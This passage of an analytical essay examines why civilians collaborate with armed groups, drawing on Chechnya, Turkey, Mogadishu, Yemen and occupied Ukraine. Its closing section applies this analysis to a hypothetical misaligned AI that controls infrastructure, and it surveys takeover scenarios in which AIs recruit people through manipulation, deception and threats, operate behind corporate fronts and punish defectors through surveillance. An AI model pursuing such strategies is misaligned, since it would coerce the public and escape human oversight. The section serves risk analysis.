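Lyall's explanation is that the Chechen soldiers belonged to the same dense networks of family and acquaintance as the villagers, so they were better at working out who the insurgents were. Good Authority's *Ethnic identity and insurgent violence* adds that their threats against insurgents' families were more credible. If a villager accuses his neighbour, a Chechen officer may already know that the two families have quarrelled for years over land, and which cousin is bringing the neighbour food. A Russian officer who lacks this knowledge is more likely to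 fall back on indiscriminate violence, so Lyall's explanation is close to Kalyvas's.

Lyall called the evidence for this explanation tentative and suggested that experience as an insurgent might also matter. The two explanations are hard to separate if most of the Chechen soldiers had been rebels. Experience may be more important, since former guerrillas were just as useful to the paramilitaries in Barrancabermeja, in a war that was not about ethnicity.

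Commanders may also have sent Chechen units to villages where the soldiers had relatives who would talk. If so, the same units might have done worse elsewhere. As with the shelling, a fall in attacks does not prove that more people collaborated.

### Feuds among insurgents

Staniland (2012) gave the state a much smaller role. He argued that ethnic insurgents usually join the government because other insurgents are trying to kill them, a process he called "fratricidal flipping". He developed the idea from the Sunni revolt in Iraq and then examined Kashmir and Sri Lanka, where only some insurgent groups defected, and at different times. Lethal feuds were the dominant trigger in those wars. Government policy mattered mainly because it gave defectors somewhere to go and protected them.

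Anbar supports both parts of this argument, since the tribes needed American protection as well as a quarrel with al-Qaeda in Iraq.

In Chechnya, feuds explain the first defectors better than the later ones. The clashes of 1998 and 1999 came before the Russian army returned, and they help explain why a Sufi cleric who had supported independence would rather work with Moscow than with Basayev. But Khambiyev stayed with Maskhadov through more than four years of war and surrendered because the other side held his relatives, not because of a feud with the jihadists. The same is probably true of many ordinary fighters who came over because of threats to their families.

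Governments can also encourage defection. In *Militias as a tool for Encouraging Ethnic Defection*, Voller used secret police and intelligence files to study Iraq's Ba'athist government, which fought Kurdish separatists, and Sudan's governments during the southern rebellion of 1955–72. He argues that they created militias of Kurds and southerners partly to encourage more people to defect. A militia shows others in the group that some of their own people support the government. It can also deepen existing divisions, and its members come to depend on the state because their neighbours regard them as traitors. Voller accepts Staniland's point that governments struggle to bring about defection unless the insurgents are already fighting among themselves.

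### Kurdish village guards, and why few Turks joined the PKK

Most Kurds who fought for Turkey had never been rebels. In 1985 the government began to arm villagers in the south-east as village guards to defend their settlements against the PKK. The army wanted people who knew the area and spoke Kurdish. Some entire tribes joined, and those with old feuds could use the state's weapons and backing against their rivals. Other villages joined under heavy official pressure. The force still had about 75,000 members in 2023, two years before the PKK announced that it would disband.

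A guard could usually stay at home among his relatives, so the state did not have to cut him off from his community as Kadyrov's commanders did with their recruits. He also did not have to give up being a Kurd. For many guards, the tribe or village probably mattered more in daily life than the nation the PKK claimed to represent, and they could stay loyal to their tribe or village while fighting the PKK.

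Very few ethnic Turks sided with the PKK. Kalyvas thought it would be hard to find any fighting for it, though some small Turkish revolutionary groups allied themselves with it. Ethnic loyalty could explain why so few Turks helped the PKK, but not why tens of thousands of Kurds served the state. Territorial control explains both, because the Turkish state could reach most Kurdish villages with soldiers and salaries, whereas the PKK never ruled the cities where most Turks lived and could not have protected a Turk who helped it there.

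Ethnic defection should also be rare where the stronger side does not want recruits, either because it intends to expel the other group or because it trusts none of that group's members. For a time Russia came close to this in Chechnya. Its troops treated almost every man between 16 and 60 as a suspect, and thousands of Chechens joined the insurgents. Many Russian officers still distrusted Kadyrov's men after Moscow armed them.

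Staniland expected governments to be selective about which defectors they accept, because a faction that its rivals have already shattered has too few men and guns to be worth protecting. The insurgents who most need to change sides may therefore be the ones the state is least willing to take.

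## Mogadishu, Yemen and occupied Ukraine: power through payments, papers and networks

In Turkey and Chechnya, the state that paid salaries and issued identity cards also had soldiers nearby, so it is hard to separate the effect of the salaries and cards from that of the soldiers. In some wars, one side holds the ground while the other can still reach people's money. If people there obey whoever can reach their money, territorial control is too narrow a measure of power.

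Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite can do without regular negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. An emperor could have anyone beheaded, but had trouble getting at people who lived out of his sight. A modern democracy cannot behead its critics, but it can tax their wages at source and look up their records. The two kinds of power give four types of state:

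| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Weak despotic power | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (modern democracies) |
| Strong despotic power | Imperial (ancient Rome) | Authoritarian (the Soviet Union) |

Mann defined a state partly by its monopoly on making binding rules. No side has that monopoly in a contested country, so a narrower term, infrastructural control, is more useful there. It means the power to grant, deny or monitor people's use of payments, electricity, communications and official papers. An armed group can have some of this power without owning a bank or running a land registry.

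### Tax bills in government territory

African Union troops drove al-Shabaab, an Islamist group affiliated with al-Qaeda, out of Mogadishu, the Somali capital, in 2011. The group no longer controls the city directly, but still taxes it. *Commerce under siege* (2025), by GI-TOC, a research organisation that studies organised crime, draws on more than 70 interviews in Mogadishu to explain how.

Al-Shabaab demands 2.5 percent of a business's wealth every year as zakat, the Islamic charitable tax, and charges separately for imports and property deals. It learns what people own from people who handle the paperwork, such as port employees who pass on cargo manifests. A property sale is legal only if a notary documents it, and GI-TOC identified five notaries who reportedly gave the group details of such deals. A junior municipal employee reportedly passed on such details for a 5 percent cut.

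Al-Shabaab's finance department then contacts the owner's agent, who can dispute the valuation and show documents to support a lower one. Estate agents get a phone call giving the exact details of a recent deal and a non-negotiable amount to pay. Drivers who avoid its road checkpoints may get a text message fining them twice the original tax or summoning them to a court outside government territory, according to Garowe Online's *How complex Al-Shabaab's taxation system in Somalia works*.

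People who refuse to pay risk assassination or the destruction of their business. The owners of the SYL Hotel, which stands among ministries and behind government checkpoints, reportedly refused to pay $12,500. On 14 March 2024, a month after the last demand, a suicide bomber and five gunmen attacked the hotel.

Most people pay because even a small risk of attack can outweigh the tax. Suppose an owner cares only about money and would lose everything in an attack. At a tax rate of 2.5 percent, refusing makes sense only if his risk of an attack that year is below 2.5 percent, so Al-Shabaab would have to attack just one in forty of those who refuse. Most owners also value their lives, so even fewer attacks would be enough.

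The system raised about $56 million in Mogadishu between August 2019 and August 2020, roughly a third of the group's income, which GI-TOC puts at $120–180 million a year. By comparison, the Somali government raised $404 million in domestic revenue in 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Annual Revenue and Operational Performance in the fiscal year 2025*.

### When businesses stopped paying

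In August 2022, President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud declared "total war" on al-Shabaab. The army and clan militias retook large areas outside the capital, and in January 2023 the government froze 250 bank accounts and 70 mobile money accounts. Some Mogadishu businesspeople stopped paying al-Shabaab. They switched off their phones or moved temporarily to Istanbul, Nairobi or Dubai. The offensive stalled later in 2023, and most started paying again.

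The offensive hardly touched Mogadishu, so control of the streets doesn't easily explain the change. The owners seem to have been guessing who would win, much like the Greek villagers who waited in 1949 to see whether the army would stay. The evidence is the owners' own testimony, and because paying al-Shabaab is illegal, they had reason to say they paid unwillingly.

The account freezes were probably less important than they appeared. Government statements of the amount frozen ranged from about $750,000 to $150 million. Investigators found that $13.7 million had passed through four accounts linked to one textile importer, but the accounts held less than $12 when the government froze them, possibly because someone had warned the owner.

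The government also threatened to take trading permits and property from anyone who paid al-Shabaab, but GI-TOC found no case of it doing so. If it had confiscated the property of one payer in ten, the owner in the calculation above would have refused to pay unless the risk of attack exceeded about 12 percent. That might have reduced the group's income, but it would have punished people the government could not protect.

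African Arguments' *What Al-Shabaab Understands About Somali Authority* gives another reason why people pay al-Shabaab. The group charges fixed rates at its checkpoints and gives receipts that are accepted at the next one, whereas government soldiers demand bribes at every stop. On this view, the government is losing because it governs worse than al-Shabaab. Some dealings with the group are voluntary. One struggling trading company borrowed nearly $500,000 from it in return for 20 percent of the company's profits over six years, and has since flourished.

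Predictability makes a threat more effective, because a trader has good reason to pay if payment reliably keeps him safe. Al-Qaeda in Iraq gave the tribes of Anbar no such assurance, and many of them revolted.

Al-Shabaab's power in Mogadishu rests partly on force. Its agents can kill people there, and by some estimates about a third of the city's police may be compromised to some degree. In Kalyvas's terms, the government dominates the city without fully controlling it. The European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA, reports that the group's ability to tax places outside its territory depends on the local strength of government forces, which is what his theory would predict. But once the group has the paperwork, it needs surprisingly little visible presence.

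### Two central banks in Yemen

Yemen's government lost the capital, Sanaa, to the Houthi movement in 2014 but kept the international recognition that banks depend on. It moved the central bank to the southern city of Aden in 2016, and the Houthis set up their own in Sanaa.

The Aden bank printed large quantities of new rial notes to pay soldiers and officials. The Houthis banned these notes at the end of 2019, which split the currency. The Sana'a Center's *Sana'a Introduces New Currency in Central Bank Face-off* reports that by June 2024 a dollar cost about 532 old rials or nearly 1,800 new ones, and about 90 percent of the old notes were in Houthi territory. A ruler can enforce such a ban just by being able to punish local traders who accept the banned notes.

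The authorities in Aden tried to end the split by ordering everyone to exchange old notes for new ones at face value within 60 days. Someone with 532,000 old rials, worth about $1,000, would have received new notes worth about $300. The Houthis offered to buy old notes held in government areas at close to the market rate.

In March 2024 the Houthis issued a 100-rial coin. On 2 April the central bank in Aden gave all banks 60 days to move their headquarters there from Sanaa. Arab News' *Yemen's Central Bank revokes licenses of 6 Sanaa banks* (2024) reported that it blacklisted six banks that had not complied and revoked their licences in July. The revocations threatened Houthi areas' access to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international transfers. In return, the Houthis banned 13 Aden banks and threatened to prosecute any bank that shared information with the Aden authorities.

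The measures hurt ordinary people on both sides. An editorial in The National (2024) reported that many Yemenis could no longer send or receive money by wire, and that the dispute disrupted the remittances that many families live on. On 23 July the two sides agreed to cancel all their recent measures against banks. The Houthi leader had threatened to attack banks and airports in Saudi Arabia, the government's main backer, so the government probably did not give way for financial reasons alone.

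The authorities in Aden could not force the banks to leave Sanaa, even though they could make banking there very expensive. The Houthis could reach the banks' staff and computers, and could seize the assets of any bank that obeyed Aden. The banks also had commercial reasons to stay, because most of their business customers were in and around Sanaa.

American sanctions seem to have had more effect. After the United States listed the Houthis as a foreign terrorist organisation in March 2025, the Aden bank announced that most Sanaa-based banks had told it in writing that they would move their headquarters. But a bank can move its head office on paper while its branches and customers stay under Houthi rule. The Houthis also kept issuing money. In July 2025 they introduced a 50-rial coin and a 200-rial note, and Aden responded by relocating the deposit insurance agency, according to South24 Center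 (2025).

None of this is known to have turned people in Sanaa against their rulers. When banks there ran short of cash in May 2024, dozens of depositors protested outside one of them, even though the Houthis suppress demonstrations. But they were demanding their savings, and they would have been no safer from the Houthis during a cash shortage if they had demanded more.

### Russian passports in occupied Ukraine

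Russia controls the territory of occupied Ukraine and runs the services there. This is an occupation in a war between states, not a civil war. Russia has both troops and services in place, so the case shows what a ruler can do with paperwork once it has troops on the ground, but cannot show whether services could replace them.

Russia declared in September 2022 that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions. Under a decree of April 2023, residents who had not taken Russian citizenship by 1 July 2024 would count as foreigners. A March 2025 decree required Ukrainians without Russian papers to legalise their status or leave by 10 September.

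The Associated Press reported in March 2024 that residents of occupied Ukraine needed a Russian passport to prove that they owned their homes and to keep their pensions and health care. Physicians for Human Rights documented at least 15 cases in 2023 in which people without one were denied vital medical care. Some hospitals had a passport desk. The occupation authorities also seized homes as "ownerless" when their owners had fled. To prevent this, an owner usually had to appear in person with Russian papers. In the Kherson region, the occupiers rerouted internet traffic through Russia in 2022, Ukrainian mobile networks stopped working, and residents had to buy Russian SIM cards.

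By March 2025, 3.5 million people in the four regions had received Russian passports, according to Russia's interior minister. Russian officials present such figures as a sign of support, but the more people are forced to comply with a requirement, the weaker their compliance is as evidence of support. Suppose that 20 percent of residents favour Russia and all of them take a passport, and that 95 percent of the others also take one because they need medicine or a pension. Then about 21 percent of passport holders favour Russia, barely more than in the whole population.

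Applying for a Russian passport before the penalties began is better evidence of loyalty than applying afterward, though some early applicants wanted a job or a payment. Ukraine's human rights commissioner, Dmytro Lubinets, advised people in 2023 to take the passport if they needed it to survive, which implies that he did not regard it as proof of allegiance. Another senior official urged people to refuse it.

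Crowds with Ukrainian flags greeted the soldiers who retook Kherson in November 2022, after more than eight months in which many residents had used Russian money and phones. But the crowds were not a fair sample of the earlier population, because many people who had worked for the Russians had left with them. The occupation had also been short. Kalyvas's account of long rule suggests that children who spend ten years in Russian schools may come to feel the loyalty to Russia that their papers imply.

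### Phones for fighters and informers

Russia also had military reasons to control the phone network, because residents were using their phones to tell the Ukrainian army where Russian troops were. Insurgents can also use phones to coordinate attacks and set off bombs, so it is unclear which side gains from better coverage.

In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann compared the growth of Iraq's mobile network between 2004 and 2009 with records of insurgent attacks. They found that attacks fell where coverage expanded, both across whole districts and around individual towers, and concluded that phones had made it easier for civilians to inform on insurgents.

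This fits Kalyvas's denunciation game, in which a villager who faces a 50 percent risk of retaliation keeps quiet. If a private phone call reduces the risk to 20 percent, he informs. But phone coverage also lets an army intercept calls, so tips may account for only part of the decline.

In *Technology and Collective Action* (2013), Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found the opposite in Africa, where places with mobile coverage were more likely to have organised violence. They argued that phones help groups coordinate. The results may differ because American and Iraqi troops could act on a tip within hours, while many African governments had nobody nearby to send. Neither study tested this. The Taliban, at least, feared phones enough to order Afghan companies in 2008 to switch off their towers at night. They attacked the towers of companies that refused, and so controlled when the network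 worked without owning it.

A communications shutdown cuts off informers as well as fighters. Fighting resumed on a large scale in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, on 23 September 2026, while the internet and other communications were largely disrupted. In allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report, a young woman says that shelling killed six of her relatives and that the wounded stayed at home because there was no vehicle to take them to a distant clinic. Little other news was getting out. The disruption may have hidden such deaths from the world and made it harder for people to call for help or learn which roads were safe, but it did not settle who ruled the region. The federal army used troops and artillery to advance, and pro-government militias reported on 27 September that it had taken the town of Alamata.

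### What still takes force

Control of services can affect every part of Kalyvas's rule for when defection is worthwhile. Records and phone data make defectors easier to catch, losing a pension or a bank licence adds to the penalty, and a loan gives people a reason to stay loyal. But controlling services does not stop the other side from killing people for using them.

In late 2023, Somalia's intelligence agency ordered businesses in Mogadishu to install security cameras so that the government could watch al-Shabaab. Many complied. The cameras could have helped the government find al-Shabaab's collectors, but they also showed al-Shabaab which shopkeepers were helping the government. Al-Shabaab began bombing these businesses that November. On 6 February 2024, several bombs in Bakara Market killed at least eight people, and shop owners then got anonymous calls warning them against cameras.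 The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2713 (2023)* (2025) counted ten more attacks on businesses with cameras, or their owners, in October and November 2024 alone.

Protection matters less where no armed rival can reach people. A pensioner in an occupied Ukrainian town far from the front has little to fear from Ukraine for taking a Russian passport, so a clerk can make her apply for one just by withholding her pension. The clerk still depends on the police and soldiers who keep the Ukrainian pension office closed.

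Aden's bank sanctions are the closest example of control over services working without force on the spot, but they led to a bargain rather than obedience. In Mogadishu, the government's control still depends heavily on outsiders. GI-TOC judged that al-Shabaab could not retake the city as long as African Union troops backed the government. By late November 2026, foreign troops had begun to leave, according to Garowe Online's *As foreign troops withdraw from Somalia, could al-Shabab take over?* (2026). If business owners expect al-Shabaab to return, they have even more reason to keep paying it.

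## Would people cooperate with a misaligned AI that ran their infrastructure?

In Mogadishu and Yemen, control over services brought only limited power without force. Suppose a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers and users would reject, ran payments, electricity and communications in some region. Leaving aside how that could happen, would people there cooperate with it for the same reasons that civilians cooperate with armed groups?

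No misaligned AI has run people's infrastructure, so the evidence consists of arguments, historical comparisons and a few exercises. Most of them concern whether an AI could defeat people who oppose it. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little work addresses what to do once an AI operates outside human control. The people who might live under such an AI seem to get even less attention.

### Who has written about human helpers

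Daniel Kokotajlo argued in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that a small force with a modest advantage can conquer a large society, and he gave human helpers a large role in that argument. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro, who had 168 soldiers, captured the Inca emperor and gave orders through him. Kokotajlo suggested that AI advisers could help one human faction defeat another and end up in charge themselves, using "the humans who obey them" to put down the rest.

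Readers objected that smallpox did more than Spanish cunning to defeat the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo's third case partly answers this objection, because plague played no part when Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

For cooperation, the motives of Cortés's allies matter more than the cause of the Aztecs' weakness. The allies resented their rulers and turned on them with an armed outsider's help, much as the tribes of Anbar did. This may explain why people would help an AI gain power, but not why they would obey it afterward. Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor is a closer precedent for obedience, because the emperor's subjects kept taking orders from a ruler they already knew.

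In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky discussed helpers more directly. He suggested that AIs could recruit people through manipulation, deception, threats, and sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. The recruits could rent servers and buy property, which would be hard for the authorities to identify because it would officially belong to humans. These threats and promises closely resemble two of Kalyvas's routes to collaboration, fear of punishment and the wish to side with the likely winner. Karnofsky was concerned with a limited number of useful people and did not estimate how many would agree.

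*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power to AIs even if the AIs recruit no one and have no plan to seize it. Companies and governments hand over more and more work to AIs because those that refuse fall behind their competitors. People lose influence as the economy and the state stop needing them. In this account, almost everyone cooperates without deciding to help a misaligned AI.

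In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. He expects conflict between an "AI-loyalist" bloc, whose members make their living from AI, and a resistance movement of people who have lost jobs or autonomy. His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811–12. Their revolt makes organised resistance plausible, but it was short-lived. His loyalists defend an industry that pays them, and might not defend an AI that had escaped its owners' control.

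### What surveillance would change

An AI that could read messages and payment records would make defectors easier to catch. The table uses Kalyvas's defection rule to show how much a person would have to gain for defection to be worthwhile. Death counts as a loss of 100, as in the earlier examples, and losing access to money, power and phones is assumed to be a fifth as bad.

| Chance of detection | Gain required if the penalty is death | Gain required if the penalty is loss of services |
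|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 25 | 5 |
| 50% | 100 | 20 |
| 90% | 900 | 180 |

The ordinary villager in those examples gained 10 from defecting, and a more committed one gained 50. At a 50 percent chance of detection, the committed villager would defect if the penalty were losing services, but not if it were death. At 90 percent, neither villager would defect under either penalty. Very good surveillance could therefore make up for a fairly mild penalty.

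But an AI that reads every message may still miss a conversation in a field. The organisers in the Carare sounded people out in person, one at a time, and people who knew an AI was monitoring their phones would have good reason to do the same. The risk might be very high for anything sent over the network and much lower for everything else.

Like an armed group with full control, an AI with good records would also need fewer informers, but it could manage without a policeman in every village. It could also check accusations against its records. If a man accused his creditor of sabotage, location data might show that the creditor had been elsewhere, which would make it harder to use the AI for private revenge. But records can mislead too, as the blanks in the Phoenix files did. Where people had put their phones away, the AI would again depend on neighbours, who would be most willing to talk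 if the other side could not retaliate.

### What the AI would still need people for

Rulers also need people's labour. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. AI Impacts has noted that an AI that killed everyone would lose its electricity if people still ran the power plants. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argued in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems might take over the world and keep control while depending on people for important physical tasks.

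In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how many people that would take. Cotra suggests that a thousand unskilled workers might be enough, alongside millions of robots. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee thinks the number would be in the tens of millions, because many of the tasks that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. Repairing a mine in Chile, for example, requires somebody at that mine. He also doubts that people would put up with the arrangement.

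The number of workers the AI needed would determine whose motives mattered. If it needed a thousand, it could rely on believers, well-paid volunteers or people whose relatives it had threatened, and everyone else's attitude would make little difference. If it needed forty million, that would still be only about 0.5 percent of humanity, but many of them would have to live near particular mines, ports and power lines, so the AI would depend on ordinary residents, as insurgents do.

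Lee may be too optimistic that people would refuse to cooperate with the AI. People in civil wars have put up with forced labour and conscription when the alternative was death. But a technician who keeps the grid running has more bargaining power than a farmer who pays a tax, especially if all the technicians refuse together.

That bargaining power might not last. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to sustain themselves without people within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty. The Spanish broke their treaties with their local allies after the conquest, and an AI that no longer needed workers would likewise have less reason to keep its promises to them.

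### Could a government protect people who refused?

In Ramadi, protection meant soldiers who lived nearby. Against an AI that punished people by cutting them off, it could also mean cash, generators, radios and paper records, so that those who refused could still buy food and see a doctor. If these reduced the penalty from 20 to 5, a person who gained 10 from defecting would accept up to a 67 percent chance of detection instead of 33 percent.

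American officials do not seem confident that they could provide this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's advisers. They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second round, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had begun to take over factories.

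The players thought the government was poorly prepared to shut down selected systems, and wanted secure communications and backups for essential infrastructure. In two of the four runs, they discussed the public's response, including panic and people's efforts to defend themselves. None of the report's seven main issues concerns people who might side with the AI. An exercise like this shows what officials worry about, but it is poor evidence of what residents would do.

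The government's countermeasures might also hurt the people it wanted to protect. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to attack the rogue system. He estimated that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over an area the size of the contiguous United States. He concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable, and that the first two would badly damage services people depend on.

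A government that blacked out a whole region to defeat an AI would be doing something close to indiscriminate violence. Kalyvas's theory predicts that many residents would turn to the AI if it could restore the power and the government could not. Vermeer deliberately left out less harmful local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* also cites a more hopeful RAND paper, which proposes that practical safeguards could protect infrastructure even from an AI far more capable than people.

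### Where an AI differs from an armed group

Kalyvas's theory requires at least two sides. If no human government or other rival remained, people would have nobody to defect to, and their situation would resemble a secure dictatorship more than a civil war. Karnofsky thinks that spreading AI among many companies and governments would not prevent this if the AIs coordinated against humanity. Jedlička, however, argues that a single worldwide outcome is unlikely because countries adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws. An AI that controlled only one region would still face rivals outside it, and the theory would apply best near the border, where a government could reach people.

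Villagers usually know which group is collecting their rice, but customers might not know that an AI was directing their bank and power company, especially if both had kept their names and staff. Karnofsky describes AIs that seem to be working for a company while pursuing their own plans. People unaware of the AI would not be choosing the safer side, so their cooperation would not be evidence for Kalyvas's theory.

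People might keep cooperating with the AI even after learning that it was misaligned. Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World* suggests that people might knowingly use misaligned AIs, just as medieval lords used serfs without believing that the serfs loved them. But the lords held the power, and a household that depended on the AI for heat and money would be more like the serfs. Such a household might keep cooperating because it had no alternative.

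An AI that could only cut people off from services would be weaker than most armed groups. Residents could barter, share a generator or reconnect a cable, and stopping them would take force. The AI also could not protect a repairman from government agents who wanted to kill him for working on the AI's servers. Al-Shabaab's attacks on shops with security cameras show how much such protection matters.

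But cutting people off can be a serious threat. An AI might be able to disconnect a single household with almost no effort, and a long power outage can kill someone who depends on medical equipment. Karnofsky also considers the possibility that AIs would already be operating military drones. An AI with drones could both punish and protect people, so it would be much more like an armed group.

People also have less reason to obey if obedience does not keep them safe, as in Anbar. Nobody could be sure what a misaligned AI would eventually do with those who obeyed it. Karnofsky expects that victorious AIs would by default run the world for their own goals, which might have nothing to do with human welfare. If people believed this, they would have a strong reason to resist early, while the AI still needed them.

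They might comply anyway. The AI would have an interest in treating useful people well, perhaps for years, and Kalyvas thought that villagers judge the future largely by what they see around them. People who are still being paid may therefore discount a warning that the AI will eventually betray them. Each person might also reason that by refusing he would lose his income without preventing the betrayal.

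People could also disagree about whether using the AI's services counts as collaboration. Paying taxes to insurgents counts, so paying the AI for electricity would too if the money or data strengthened it. But that definition puts a pensioner who buys heating in the same category as an engineer who repairs the AI's servers and a man who reports his neighbour to it.

Acts of cooperation with the AI would differ greatly in how much they help it and how easily people could avoid them. A government that treated every customer as an enemy would repeat the mistake of armies that punish whole villages. It would do better to focus on people whose work the AI could not easily replace, and to offer them a safe way to leave.

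### Predictions and present evidence

If the comparison holds, several things should follow:

- Most people would comply soon after the AI had secured its control, including many who hated it, so their compliance would be poor evidence of their opinions.
- They would be slow to help a human government until it had shown that it could protect them and keep services running.
- The AI would punish few people where its surveillance was nearly complete, and more where it was strong but had gaps.
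- If it cut off whole districts, people there would turn to the government, provided the government could supply and protect them.
- People who had worked for the AI and then defected would be especially useful to the government, as former guerrillas were to the paramilitaries in Barrancabermeja.

Widespread sabotage that continued for years under close surveillance and severe punishment would count against the theory. So would a finding that people's earlier opinions about AI predicted their behaviour better than the AI's power over them did.

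People's current dependence on AI is weak evidence for any of these predictions, because most users can stop or switch to a competing system without the AI punishing them. Their behaviour shows that they find the service useful or enjoyable, but not whether they would inform on a neighbour to keep it.

Jedlička cites research in which people attribute empathy or even sentience to AI systems, and he expects some of them to form attachments. Affection could therefore motivate a few helpers, as belief in a cause does in civil wars. He also expects some people to resist because they feel AI threatens their freedom. Neither the research nor his expectations show how many people would risk their lives to help or resist.

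Some people already resist AI. Jedlička's examples include hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt the data companies use to train AI, and union action by American screenwriters in 2023 to obtain rules on its use. These are good evidence that people do not always accept AI passively. But the screenwriters were bargaining with employers who needed their work and could not cut off their electricity.

A long payment network outage would reveal more about dependence, because it would show how quickly people could replace the service with cash, credit from shopkeepers and help from neighbours. But it would not show what they would do for a ruler who offered to restore the service.
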